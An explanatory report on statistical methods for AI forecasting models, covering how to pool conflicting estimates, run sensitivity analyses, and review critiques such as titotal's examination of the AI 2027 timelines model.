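Precision weighting combines the estimates instead of the densities. Each source has weight 1/(sᵢ² + bᵢ²), where sᵢ is the standard error of its estimate xᵢ and bᵢ is an allowance for bias. The combined estimate is the weighted average of the xᵢ, and its variance is 1 divided by the sum of the weights if the sources' errors are independent. In this example, the xᵢ are the logarithms of 2 and 7.

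With equal weights, every method gives a median of 3.7 months, but the distributions around it are very different.

| Distribution | 90 percent range, months | Chance of 3 to 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's surveys alone | 1.2 to 3.3 | 9% |
| METR's survey alone | 4.3 to 11.5 | 13% |
| Linear pooling | 1.4 to 10.3 | 11% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 2.3 to 6.1 | 60% |
| Precision weighting, no bias term | 2.6 to 5.3 | 77% |
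| Precision weighting, b = 0.83 for both | 1.3 to 10.4 | 32% |

Linear pooling keeps both peaks, one near 2 months and the other near 7. Logarithmic pooling has a single peak at 3.7 months, so it puts most of the probability on values that are unlikely under both surveys. Logarithmic pooling makes sense if both surveys contain random errors and the truth lies between them. If one survey is roughly right and the other is badly biased, the truth is near one of the peaks, and linear pooling is the better choice. SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at random for each run, which amounts to linear pooling of the experts' views.

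Logarithmic pooling also assigns zero probability to any value that at least one source gives zero probability, however likely it is according to the others. A modeller who has truncated a distribution to express that a parameter lies above or below some point should therefore be careful about pooling it this way.

Precision weighting without a bias term gives the narrowest range, even though the two surveys contradict each other. Their logarithms differ by 1.25, about three times the standard deviation implied by their stated errors. Adding a bias term of 0.83 for each survey reduces the gap to one standard deviation and makes the range about as wide as the linear pool's. Two sources give only a rough idea of how large the bias term should be, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that neither survey is biased.

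The bias term matters most when one source is much larger than another, because a large sample reduces random error but not the bias from, say, a badly worded question. A survey with a standard error of 0.05 gets 36 times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.3. If both also have a bias term of 0.5, it gets only 1.3 times the weight.

A modeller can also run the model separately with each value instead of combining them. With Kokotajlo's other parameters in the simple uplift model, a doubling time of 2 months puts the Automated Coder in about May 2027, and 7 months puts it in February 2029. The combined value of 3.7 months gives December 2027, a date that neither survey supports. Separate runs are better when readers would act differently in the two cases, or when further evidence may soon show which survey was wrong.

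### How fast wages adjust

Sources can also seem to disagree because one parameter stands for several things. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, AI lowers the demand for cognitive workers, so their wage would have to fall for all of them to keep their jobs. While the wage is above that level, firms lay workers off. The rigidity parameter, ξ, is the fraction of the gap between the actual wage and this lower wage that remains after a year. At 0 the wage adjusts immediately, at 0.5 the gap halves every year, and at 0.9 it takes nearly seven years to halve.

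The evidence suggests a ξ of about 0.9 for people who keep their jobs. Employers reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it in money terms, so a wage that falls only through inflation may take a decade to close a large gap. Wages look flexible for people who change jobs, which suggests a ξ closer to 0. New hires' pay moves almost one for one with productivity, and displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before.

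Korinek and colleagues choose 0.5 for all three scenarios. They argue that a large, visible and permanent shock weakens wage rigidity, noting that pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020 and that real wages fell by several percent within two years during the 2021–23 inflation. This supports a value below 0.9, but not 0.5 in particular. The inflation example is also indirect evidence, because ξ describes how fast cognitive wages fall relative to other wages, whereas inflation reduced real wages generally.

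The evidence on displaced workers also fits the parameter poorly. Their losses fall mainly on those who change occupation, but in the model someone who leaves cognitive work earns the other group's full wage immediately. The 10 to 20 percent loss is therefore mostly evidence about a cost the model leaves out. Since layoffs in the model depend on what firms pay their existing workers, the evidence on people who keep their jobs deserves more weight. Both points favour a value above 0.5.

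Korinek and colleagues also ran the model with other values of ξ. The wages in the table are relative to the path without AI.

| Result in 2030 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.75 | ξ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme: unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Extreme: unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Extreme: cognitive wage | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
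| Extreme: average wage | +1.6% | +9.7% | +11.1% | +11.9% |
| Substantial: unemployment, cognitive workers | – | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Substantial: cognitive wage | – | −0.3% | +0.7% | +1.4% |

Raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.9 changes cognitive unemployment by less than one percentage point in the substantial scenario. In the extreme scenario, it adds six points and turns a wage cut into a small rise. The average wage also rises with ξ, but it covers only people who still have jobs, so it is a misleading measure of how workers fare. Cognitive workers' total pay, which is the cognitive wage multiplied by cognitive employment, falls by about 43 percent when ξ is 0, 31 percent when it is 0.5 and 27 percent when it is 0.9. A more rigid wage makes the total loss smaller but concentrates it on those who lose their jobs.

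These runs also show that averaging parameters differs from averaging results. If ξ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9, expected cognitive unemployment in the extreme scenario is (2.6 + 24.0) / 2, or 13.3 percent. A single run at 0.5, close to the average of the two values, gives 17.9 percent. The average also depends on the scale used. The midpoint between 0 and 0.9 is 0.45, but averaging the corresponding half-lives, zero and 6.6 years, gives a half-life equivalent to a ξ of 0.81.

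The best remedy would be to give the model separate wages for existing staff and new hires, so that each body of evidence had its own parameter. Without that change, a modeller should show the extreme scenario at both 0.5 and 0.9, and also at 0 to show the effect of fully flexible wages.

### Three methods that agree

Agreement between sources can be misleading too. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began using three methods to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. Each method sets the capability level at which an Automated Coder appears, and the AI Futures Model then calculates when AI will reach it. Each author weighted the methods, and the model mixes the resulting distributions in those proportions (linear pooling).

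Uplift got the most weight, for the same reasons the modellers adopted it. It is clearer what value of uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder, and uplift minus 1 seems to grow more nearly exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and relates more directly to coding than revenue does.

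The three dates were similar, which Lifland and colleagues call a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. Kokotajlo wrote that the methods had independently given basically the same answer, and became slightly more confident in his forecast. He had to adjust it by hand, because a linear pool of three identical distributions is no narrower than any one of them.

How much extra confidence is justified depends on how independent the methods are. If n sources each have an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is

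σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For three sources, this gives:

| Correlation r | Reduction in standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 11% | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 1.07 |

If the three methods each have a standard deviation of 12 months and the correlation between any two, r, is 0.7, their average has a standard deviation of 10.7 months. Adding more methods of the same kind would hardly help, because even an unlimited number could not bring that below 10 months. Correlated methods also tend to give similar dates whether or not those dates are right. At a correlation of 0.7, the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 9 months, compared with 17 if they were independent.

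The three methods have a lot in common:

- They use the same equations and the same projections of computing power and staff. Halstead calls these input series rough and notes that nobody had updated them since December.
- They use the same capability scale, with the frontier currently at 161 ECI points and rising by 15 a year.
- The same person chooses the parameters for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland did look at the simplified uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.
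- Some parameters depend on impressions of the same AI models. One is the required time horizon, which Kokotajlo lowered because of Opus 4.6. The staff surveys behind the uplift method likewise record employees' impressions of Anthropic's models.
- Anthropic is the source of the uplift surveys and also of the revenue growth that the authors use as a reference.
- All three leave out a possible shortage of training data.

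METR's task results, employees' answers and customers' payments can go wrong in different ways, so the correlation is below 1, but three dates are not enough to estimate it. A simulation could estimate the part that comes from shared inputs by drawing those inputs once per run, using them in all three methods and measuring how closely the resulting dates move together. This would leave out errors in the authors' common judgement, so the true correlation would probably be higher.

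The authors' median dates for the Automated Coder differ by up to 26 months. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Part of this spread comes from adjustments that Halstead and Lifland made outside the model. Even so, agreement between methods under one person's parameters is weak evidence that those parameters are right.

Kokotajlo also considered a fourth estimate, based on how closely events have followed *AI 2027*, a scenario his group published in April 2025. The scenario put the Automated Coder at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. If progress runs at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, those 1.75 years become 2.33, which gives mid-2027. At 60 percent, the date is early 2028. He moved his forecast one month earlier because of this estimate. It doesn't use the model's equations, but the same group wrote the scenario and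 graded it.

By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded that the model underestimated how much AI was speeding up research. The similarity of the three dates had not helped to reveal this problem, because all three came from that model.

### Checking one number against another

A model's equations can also connect estimates of different quantities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's overall progress has roughly doubled in pace and calculates the labour uplift this would require. She then compares the result with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12.

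| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI has doubled the pace of overall progress | 2 | METR's estimate of the pace, and its judgement that AI is the main cause |
| Algorithms have sped up, but growth in training compute has not | 2.5 to 3 for algorithms | Assumption about how much earlier progress came from algorithms |
| Allowance for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause | 2 to 3 for algorithms | Judgement |
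| Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally | 2² to 3², or 4 to 9 for labour | Assumption |
| Easy discoveries run out faster | Perhaps 10 for labour today | Judgement |

The second step is arithmetic. If better algorithms supplied a share s of earlier progress, they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, with the contribution from other sources unchanged. That is 2.5 times as fast if the share was two thirds, and 3 times as fast if it was half.

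The squaring step assumes that the speed-up in algorithms equals the labour uplift to the power 0.5. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 3.5 to 7.4. If experiments are a tighter bottleneck and the exponent is 0.4, the range becomes 5.7 to 15.6.

The last step allows for diminishing returns. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easier improvements sooner, so labour has to grow faster to sustain the new pace. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain and considers substantially higher or lower values plausible.

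The match with the uplift of 12 that staff reported is weaker evidence than it seems, mainly because many other numbers would also have matched. Applying Cotra's second and fourth steps to the ends of METR's range for the overall pace (1.3 and 3 times the old pace) gives a labour uplift of between 2 and 25, even before accounting for diminishing returns. A reported uplift of 5 or 20 would therefore have fitted too. If staff overstated their uplift twofold, the true value would be 6, which is still within Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

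The numbers may not measure the same thing either. Cotra's uplift means that researchers do everything faster, including thinking and reading, as if they had ten days for each calendar day. As with the earlier staff survey, employees may mean only that they finish certain tasks faster. Their figure also describes the present, whereas METR's estimate covers the year to October, and uplift was probably lower for most of that year.

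AI may also not be the only cause of the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Davidson suggests that research effort became more productive, and if so, a smaller uplift would explain the same acceleration.

The calculation is more informative about low values. With Cotra's exponent of 0.5, a labour uplift of 2 makes algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, which is at or below the bottom of METR's range. An uplift of 12 makes overall progress 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast, well inside the range. If AI caused most of the acceleration, the labour uplift at Anthropic was probably well above 2, but the calculation can't distinguish 6 from 12. An assumptions register should class both the 10 and the 12 as support for scale only. Averaging them to 11 with a narrow range would treat a loose consistency check as two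 measurements.

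## Finding which weak assumptions decide the result

Most scenario models of AI contain more weakly supported parameters than anyone has time to research. Sensitivity analysis shows which of them strongly affect the result. A modeller can first change one parameter at a time, then vary them all together, then work out how much of the spread in results each one causes, and finally change the equations.

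The four-factor productivity formula of Korinek and colleagues is short enough that a reader can do most of this analysis by hand. Labour's share of income is 0.6 in every scenario, and the other three factors vary.

| 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per use | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Product of the three | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
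| Product × 0.6 | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Productivity gain in the full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

The formula gives a slightly high result in the extreme scenario because it holds each task's share of total spending fixed. That share falls as AI makes the task cheaper, so further savings on the task have less effect.

### One parameter at a time

Starting from the substantial scenario, a modeller moves each input to its modest and extreme values and leaves the other two alone.

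| Input changed | Productivity gain at its modest value | Productivity gain at its extreme value | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks | 2.2% | 5.4% | 3.2 |
| Diffusion | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3.2 |
| Gain per use | 2.2% | 5.8% | 3.6 |

The gain per use seems to matter most, but the ranking depends on the starting point. From the modest scenario, moving diffusion to its extreme value triples the result, while moving the gain per use multiplies it by 2.7 and affected tasks by 2.5.

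This method also misses combined effects. The three increases add 2.2, 1.6 and 2.5 percentage points, which suggests a gain of about 9.5 percent if all three happen. The actual figure is 14.4 percent, because the inputs multiply.

Changing one parameter at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of parameters grows. Andrea Saltelli, a statistician known for his work on sensitivity analysis, and Paola Annoni illustrated this with geometry in 2010. If a box represents every possible combination of parameter values, changing one at a time from the centre never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the box. That ball fills 52 percent of the box with three parameters, but only 0.25 percent with ten.

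### All parameters together

The next step is to draw all three inputs at random. If they are independent and each is log-uniform between its modest and extreme values, the median productivity gain is 3.2 percent, and 90 percent of the draws fall between 1.4 and 7.4 percent. The chance of a gain above 10 percent is 0.8 percent.

The extreme scenario is so unlikely here because it requires all three inputs to be in the top tenth of their ranges at once. Each has a 10 percent chance of being there, so the chance that all three are is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

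That calculation fails if the inputs rise and fall together. If a single cause moved all three in step, the chance of all three being in the top tenth would be 10 percent, the same as for any one of them. The chance of a gain above 10 percent would rise to 12 percent, and the 90 percent range would widen to between 0.8 and 12.4 percent.

These inputs are probably correlated, because a more capable AI can do more tasks, saves more time on each and gives people more reason to use it. But AI may help less with the tasks it reaches later, which would lower the average gain per use as the share of affected tasks rises. Anyone who assigns probabilities to the three scenarios has to choose a correlation, and that choice needs its own row in the assumptions register.

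### Dividing up the variance

Random draws show how wide the spread is, but not which parameter causes it. The mathematician Ilya Sobol devised indices that do this, and Saltelli developed efficient ways to calculate them. The first-order index of a parameter Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the model's result. To find the numerator, the modeller fixes Xᵢ, averages the result over all the other parameters, and repeats this for many values of Xᵢ. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance, is the share that Xᵢ causes by itself.

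Taking logarithms makes this easy for the productivity formula because it turns the product into a sum. The variance of a uniform distribution is its width squared, divided by 12, and the width for each input here is the width of its range on the logarithmic scale.

| Input | Extreme value / modest value | Width (logarithm) | Width squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 3.00 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 40% |
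| Gain per use | 2.67 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 32% |
| Affected tasks | 2.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 28% |

An index also shows how much research on an input could reduce the uncertainty in the result. Learning the true value of diffusion, the most influential input, would remove 40 percent of the variance. The standard deviation would fall by only 23 percent, because it is the square root of the variance.

These shares describe the logarithm of the productivity gain. For the percentage gain itself, the first-order indices are 37, 30 and 26 percent, which add up to about 92. The remaining 8 percent comes from interactions, because a change in diffusion matters more when the other two inputs are high. A parameter's total index includes both its own effect and its interactions, and for diffusion it is 43 percent. A parameter with a low first-order index can still have a high total index, so only a low total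 index justifies fixing the parameter at one value.

Saltelli's method needs N(k + 2) runs to estimate both indices for k parameters, where N is the size of the random sample. With 33 parameters and a sample of 1,000, that is 35,000 runs, which is practical only for a fast model. Both indices also assume that the parameters are independent. If they are correlated, the variance no longer splits into a separate share for each parameter.

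A bigger weakness is that the indices depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. In the survey of US adults by Korinek and colleagues, the middle half of answers for the gain per use ran from 0.09 to 1.02, a ratio of more than 11. The corresponding ratios for affected tasks and diffusion were both slightly under 3. When those ranges replace the scenario values, the gain per use accounts for 73 percent of the variance and diffusion for only 13 percent. The formula is the same in both cases, so the finding that diffusion matters most partly reflects how widely the modellers spaced their scenarios.

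If the question is whether AI raises or lowers the average wage, finding the parameter value at which the answer changes can be more useful than measuring variance. Korinek and colleagues give an approximate formula for this value in a version of their model without unemployment. With the substantial scenario's values, AI raises the average wage only if the elasticity of capital supply is above about 1.3. The model uses 3, but the evidence supports only the scale of that figure, so a weakly supported parameter can determine whether wages rise or fall.

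### Influence and support together

A modeller should spend the most effort on parameters that strongly influence the results but have weak support. The next table adds a second result, net displacement, which is the share of workers' tasks that moves to capital minus the new tasks that people gain. This is approximately affected tasks × diffusion × automation share × (1 − reinstatement ratio). The table again uses logarithms and the scenario ranges.

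| Input for 2030 | Share of variance, productivity | Share of variance, net displacement | Class of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 40% | 42% | Direction only |
| Gain per use | 32% | 0 | Direction only |
| Affected tasks | 28% | 29% | Scale only |
| Reinstatement ratio | 0 | 17% | Value from a proxy for 0.50, judgement for the rest |
| Automation share | 0 | 12% | Value from a proxy for 0.50 and 0.75, direction only for 0.90 |

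Diffusion is the obvious place to start, since it has the largest share in both columns and the evidence on it supports only a direction. A single ranking for the whole model would hide that the gain per use matters a great deal to someone studying growth but doesn't affect the estimate of how many tasks workers lose.

The table omits the mid-2026 readings because the 2030 values don't depend on them. Even a perfect survey of AI use today would improve only the early part of each path, without changing the spread in 2030. To use such data for 2030, the modeller would have to derive the 2030 values from the observed growth rate. A second survey would help with that. On the model's curves, diffusion in mid-2027 is 12 percent in the modest scenario, 16 percent in the substantial one and 19 percent in the extreme one, so a survey of workers accurate to a percentage point or two could distinguish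 the scenarios.

### Changing the equations

All of these methods take the model's equations as given. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, AI speeds up the discovery of ideas only by enlarging the economy and therefore research budgets. Even in the extreme scenario, this raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6 percent by 2030, and the full long-run effect would be about 10 percent. In a sensitivity analysis, the research parameters would therefore hardly matter. But the model has no link from new ideas back to better AI, and if a modeller added one, the same parameters could become decisive.

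The AI Futures Model shows how large such changes can be. Its predecessor, which accompanied *AI 2027*, forecast a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, only much faster and more cheaply. With parameters at their medians and an accelerating time horizon, the old model put this AI in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years as follows:

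| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | About 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as an input to progress | About 1 year |

Only the top row shows an ordinary change of parameters. The two-year row comes partly from diminishing returns. The old model contained an unnoticed assumption that software improvements would not get harder to find, and none of its parameter ranges represented that assumption.

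To test a structural assumption, a modeller has to write an alternative set of equations and run both versions. The parameters may need to change too, because changing only the equations could produce a combination of assumptions that nobody believes. With Kokotajlo's values, replacing accelerating growth in the time horizon with steady exponential growth delays the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. If the horizon also doubles every four months, as it had recently, the date becomes 2030. Kokotajlo adds that someone who believes in steady growth would probably interpret long horizons differently, and might therefore require a different horizon for the Automated Coder.

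### From 2028 to 2049

Thomas Kwa of METR found that one parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It controls whether the time horizon's growth is steady or accelerating.

If the time horizon's next doubling takes an amount of progress τ, the one after it takes dτ, then d²τ, and so on, where d is the growth factor. At d = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 each doubling is easier than the last. The total for n doublings is

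τ(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is below 1, this total never exceeds τ/(1 − d) no matter how many doublings it covers, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date.

The effect of d depends on how many doublings remain. Suppose the 80 percent horizon is now 8 hours and the next doubling takes four months. Kokotajlo asks whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. The table shows how long it would take to reach the required horizon in each case, ignoring changes in computing power and any help from AI.

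| Growth factor d | Months until a one-month horizon | Months until a 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 15 | 31 |
| 0.92 | 15 | 35 |
| 1.00 | 18 | 58 |
| 1.05 | 19 | 83 |

d changes the date by only a few months if the requirement is one month, but by more than four years if it is 100 years. In the full model, computing power and staff also grow more slowly in later years, which pushes late dates back further.

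The support for any particular value of d is weak. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which the modellers published in December 2025, gives two arguments for a value below 1. The first is that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so a trend that reaches such an AI with finite resources must accelerate at some point. The second is that very long tasks depend mainly on planning and correcting mistakes, skills that carry over between long tasks, whereas short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge.

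Both arguments support acceleration, but they don't show when it starts. Lifland's intuition is that it becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he thinks the formula puts too much of it at short horizons relative to long ones. The median value of 0.92 came from intuition and a rough check against the past, which 0.7 fitted badly. Few parameters in the model have as much influence on the basis of as little evidence.

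### Kwa's model with eight parameters

Kwa's alternative to the 33-parameter model has only eight and doesn't use time horizons. Its main equation gives the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Researchers work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half of all tasks doubles the effective workforce and automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, while β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

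A second equation makes f an S-shaped function of C × S, which measures the capability of the best AI. The curve's steepness, v, determines how much C × S must grow to automate more work. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. Going from 50 to 73 percent automation requires multiplying C × S by e^(1/v), which is 4.5 at the low end of the range and 67 at the high end.

The median date for 99 percent automation of AI research is 2032. To find out which parameters most affect this date, Kwa fixed one at a time, drew the others at random and recorded the median, much as in calculating a first-order Sobol index. Both 1/v and β had a large effect. Fixing β at 0.9, near the top of its range, gives a median of about 2034. When 1/v is fixed instead, it has to exceed 3.6 for the median to reach 2036. Kwa concludes that dates after 2036 generally require high values of both.

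The value of 1/v strongly affects how long automation takes. In early 2026, computing power (C) in the model grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency (S) fivefold, so C × S grows 13-fold. If that pace continued, going from 50 to 99 percent automation would take 2.7 years with 1/v at 1.5 and 7.5 years with 1/v at 4.2. The balance between labour and computing power has much less effect, because both are growing fast.

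Kwa suggests estimating v by repeating uplift studies over time, or by giving older AI models the tasks people now give to newer ones. METR's later pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 is a small step toward such an estimate.

Having fewer parameters makes the model easier to check, but also hides some of the uncertainty. The model fixes the paths for staff and computing power, as well as the initial growth rate of software efficiency. AI never automates all the work, and time horizons cannot accelerate the forecast because they aren't in the model. Kwa deliberately made several of these assumptions conservative. He spent about 15 hours on the project and describes his parameter ranges as educated guesses. He puts little weight on the exact date.

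He also takes the result as evidence that the larger model's conclusions still hold when the model is simplified. This evidence is limited because his milestone is 99 percent automation of all AI research, whereas an Automated Coder automates only coding. Two models can give similar dates for different events and still make different predictions about how AI will develop.

Extra parameters are worth adding to a model if they help answer a question that a simpler model can't. The AI Futures Model also estimates how fast progress continues after coding is automated, and Kwa doesn't offer his model for that purpose. Kwa's eight-parameter model is a better starting point for estimating when most AI research will be automated, because readers can see where the answer comes from. Readers can then use the larger model to test what Kwa's leaves out.

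### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published the most detailed outside examination of a model of this kind. titotal went through the equations and code of the *AI 2027* timelines model and called it "bad".

Much of the critique concerned the accelerating curve, which the modellers had weighted at 45 percent. Each doubling of the horizon took 10 percent less time than the last, and the model held that figure fixed in every run. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve becomes infinite after 45 months (4.5 / 0.1), whatever the starting horizon. An AI starting with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one starting with 15 minutes.

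The modellers replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the initial doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI must have a longer initial doubling time, which moves the whole curve later. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example and a general reason to be careful about changing one parameter at a time, but it doesn't justify the figure of 10 percent.

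titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI had slowed research down a few years earlier. The cause was an error in the code. The model had to fill in values between a research speed-up of 1.1 in the present and 8.5 with a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06. The modellers had meant to interpolate only the part that AI adds, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.87. Correcting this delayed the median date by about nine months.

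Fixing every problem found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few that the modellers found themselves, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent.

titotal showed as well that different curves could fit the past data about equally well and then diverge. One became infinite by 2030, while another had reached a horizon of only a few months by then. The modellers agreed with this point.

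The modellers accepted part of the critique in the later AI Futures Model, which replaces the faulty interpolation and lets users choose steady or slowing growth in the time horizon. They also say that only some of its parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They kept accelerating growth as an option, and on reflection thought the earlier model should have given it more than a 45 percent weight. They discovered themselves that the earlier model had left out diminishing returns.

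### The case for flawed but explicit models

titotal's broader objection was that people should not base life decisions on models without strong theoretical or empirical support. The modellers answered that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school makes an assumption about how soon AI will transform the profession, even if they refuse to state a probability.

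*The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal's critique, praises the technical work but calls the philosophical conclusions too confident. titotal had recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The response expresses doubt that such plans exist for AI governance, or that they would be good if they did. It also argues that being unprepared for fast progress could do so much harm that it may make sense to act as though progress will be fast. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thanks titotal and adds that most other claims about AI's future would do worse under the same scrutiny.

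Zvi's comparison is a reason to examine the other forecasts as closely, but it doesn't make this one reliable. The argument that one mistake would do more harm than the other is stronger, though it only requires fast progress to be likely enough to matter. A government that would prepare for a superhuman coder at a 10 percent probability would have done the same at 30 or 55 percent, so the errors titotal found would not have changed its decision. A company that would restructure only above 50 percent would have been misled by the 55 percent figure.

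Publishing the equations and code also let an outsider find the errors and measure their effect. Nobody could have traced a nine-month mistake to one line of an intuitive forecast. But publishing them only helps if someone checks them, and the model had reached a large audience before titotal's critique appeared.

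## Testing the model against outcomes and revising it

Outsiders can check a model's equations as soon as its authors publish them, but checking its forecasts takes longer because somebody has to write down its predictions and wait for the outcomes.

### Predictions with a date

A testable prediction names a quantity, a date, the source that will measure it, and how likely each range of answers is. In the economic model of Korinek and colleagues, for example, people use AI on 12, 16 or 19 percent of the relevant occasions in mid-2027, depending on the scenario. A modeller who plans to test this should choose now both the survey and the rule for converting its answers into this percentage. Once the results are out, the modeller may be tempted to pick a rule that suits a favoured scenario.

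The prediction also needs a rule for uncertain readings. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 sets a threshold for acceleration caused by AI. As Cotra summarises it, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In November, METR's 95 percent interval for the company's pace was 1.5 to 2.8 times its earlier rate, which put the threshold well inside the interval. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but earlier that week the company had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. They would have had less room to disagree if the policy had stated how probable a crossing must be before it counts.

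Once the outcome is known, the modeller can change the parameters, the equations or only the stated confidence.

| Result of the comparison | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Many ordinary runs of the model match the outcome | Keep the equations and update the parameters |
| Only rare runs match, or those that match get other known facts wrong | Look for a missing mechanism and change the equations |
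| The measurement is too rough to separate good runs from bad ones | Leave the central forecast alone and widen the ranges |

### Why past data are a weak test

Modellers in many fields backtest their models by giving them old data and checking their predictions for years that have already passed. Thomas Kwa writes in the METR note on his eight-parameter model that he would like to do this but that it probably isn't feasible. The main effect his model describes is AI's automation of research, and very little of that happened before 2025.

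A backtest could reveal little about which values in Kwa's ranges are right. Suppose AI could do 37.5 percent of research tasks in January 2026, the middle of his range, and the capability of the best AI (his C × S) had grown 13-fold a year until then. AI could then do about 2 percent of the tasks in January 2024 if his parameter 1/v is 1.5, and 15 percent if it is 4.2. Labour has a small exponent in his equation, so research output in early 2024 differs by only about 3 percent between the two settings, even though they differ by almost five years in how long AI takes to go from 50 to 99 percent automation. To choose between them, a backtest would need to measure research output in 2024 to within 3 percent, but METR's interval for Anthropic's pace spans nearly a factor of two, even with inside access.

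Old data can still expose mistakes. When titotal ran the *AI 2027* timelines model backwards, it implied that AI had slowed research down. Old data can also be used to test the parts of a model that don't depend on automation, such as the trend in computing power. But a good fit to past data is weak support for a model if the modeller had already seen the data when choosing the equations.

### Keeping the runs that match

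When a new observation arrives, the simplest way to update a Monte Carlo model is to discard the runs that don't match it. If the observation is 1.7 and the tolerance is 0.1, the modeller keeps only the runs that gave a value between 1.6 and 1.8 for the date of the observation, then recalculates the forecast from them. Statisticians call this conditioning on the observation.

Population geneticists developed the same idea in the late 1990s as approximate Bayesian computation, for models too complicated to yield a formula for the probability of the data. A smaller tolerance brings the answer closer to the exact Bayesian one but leaves fewer runs. The statistician Richard Wilkinson pointed out that the tolerance also represents an assumption about error. Keeping every run within 0.1 gives the exact answer if we assume that the model's output differs from the observation by an error equally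 likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. A modeller should therefore choose the tolerance based on how wrong the measurement and the model could be.

History matching, which began with engineers adjusting models of oil reservoirs, has a more modest aim. It rules out parameter settings that are clearly incompatible with the data and assigns no probabilities to the rest. Each run gets a score:

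|observed − predicted| / √(observation variance + model-error variance)

The observation variance describes measurement error. The model-error variance allows for the model being inexact even with the best parameter values. Runs that score above 3 are usually excluded, because at least 95 percent of any single-peaked distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean. Runs below the cut-off remain in use for now, but a later observation may exclude them.

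### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR provided unusually direct evidence in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, until 29 October, with a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

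The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says AECI rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

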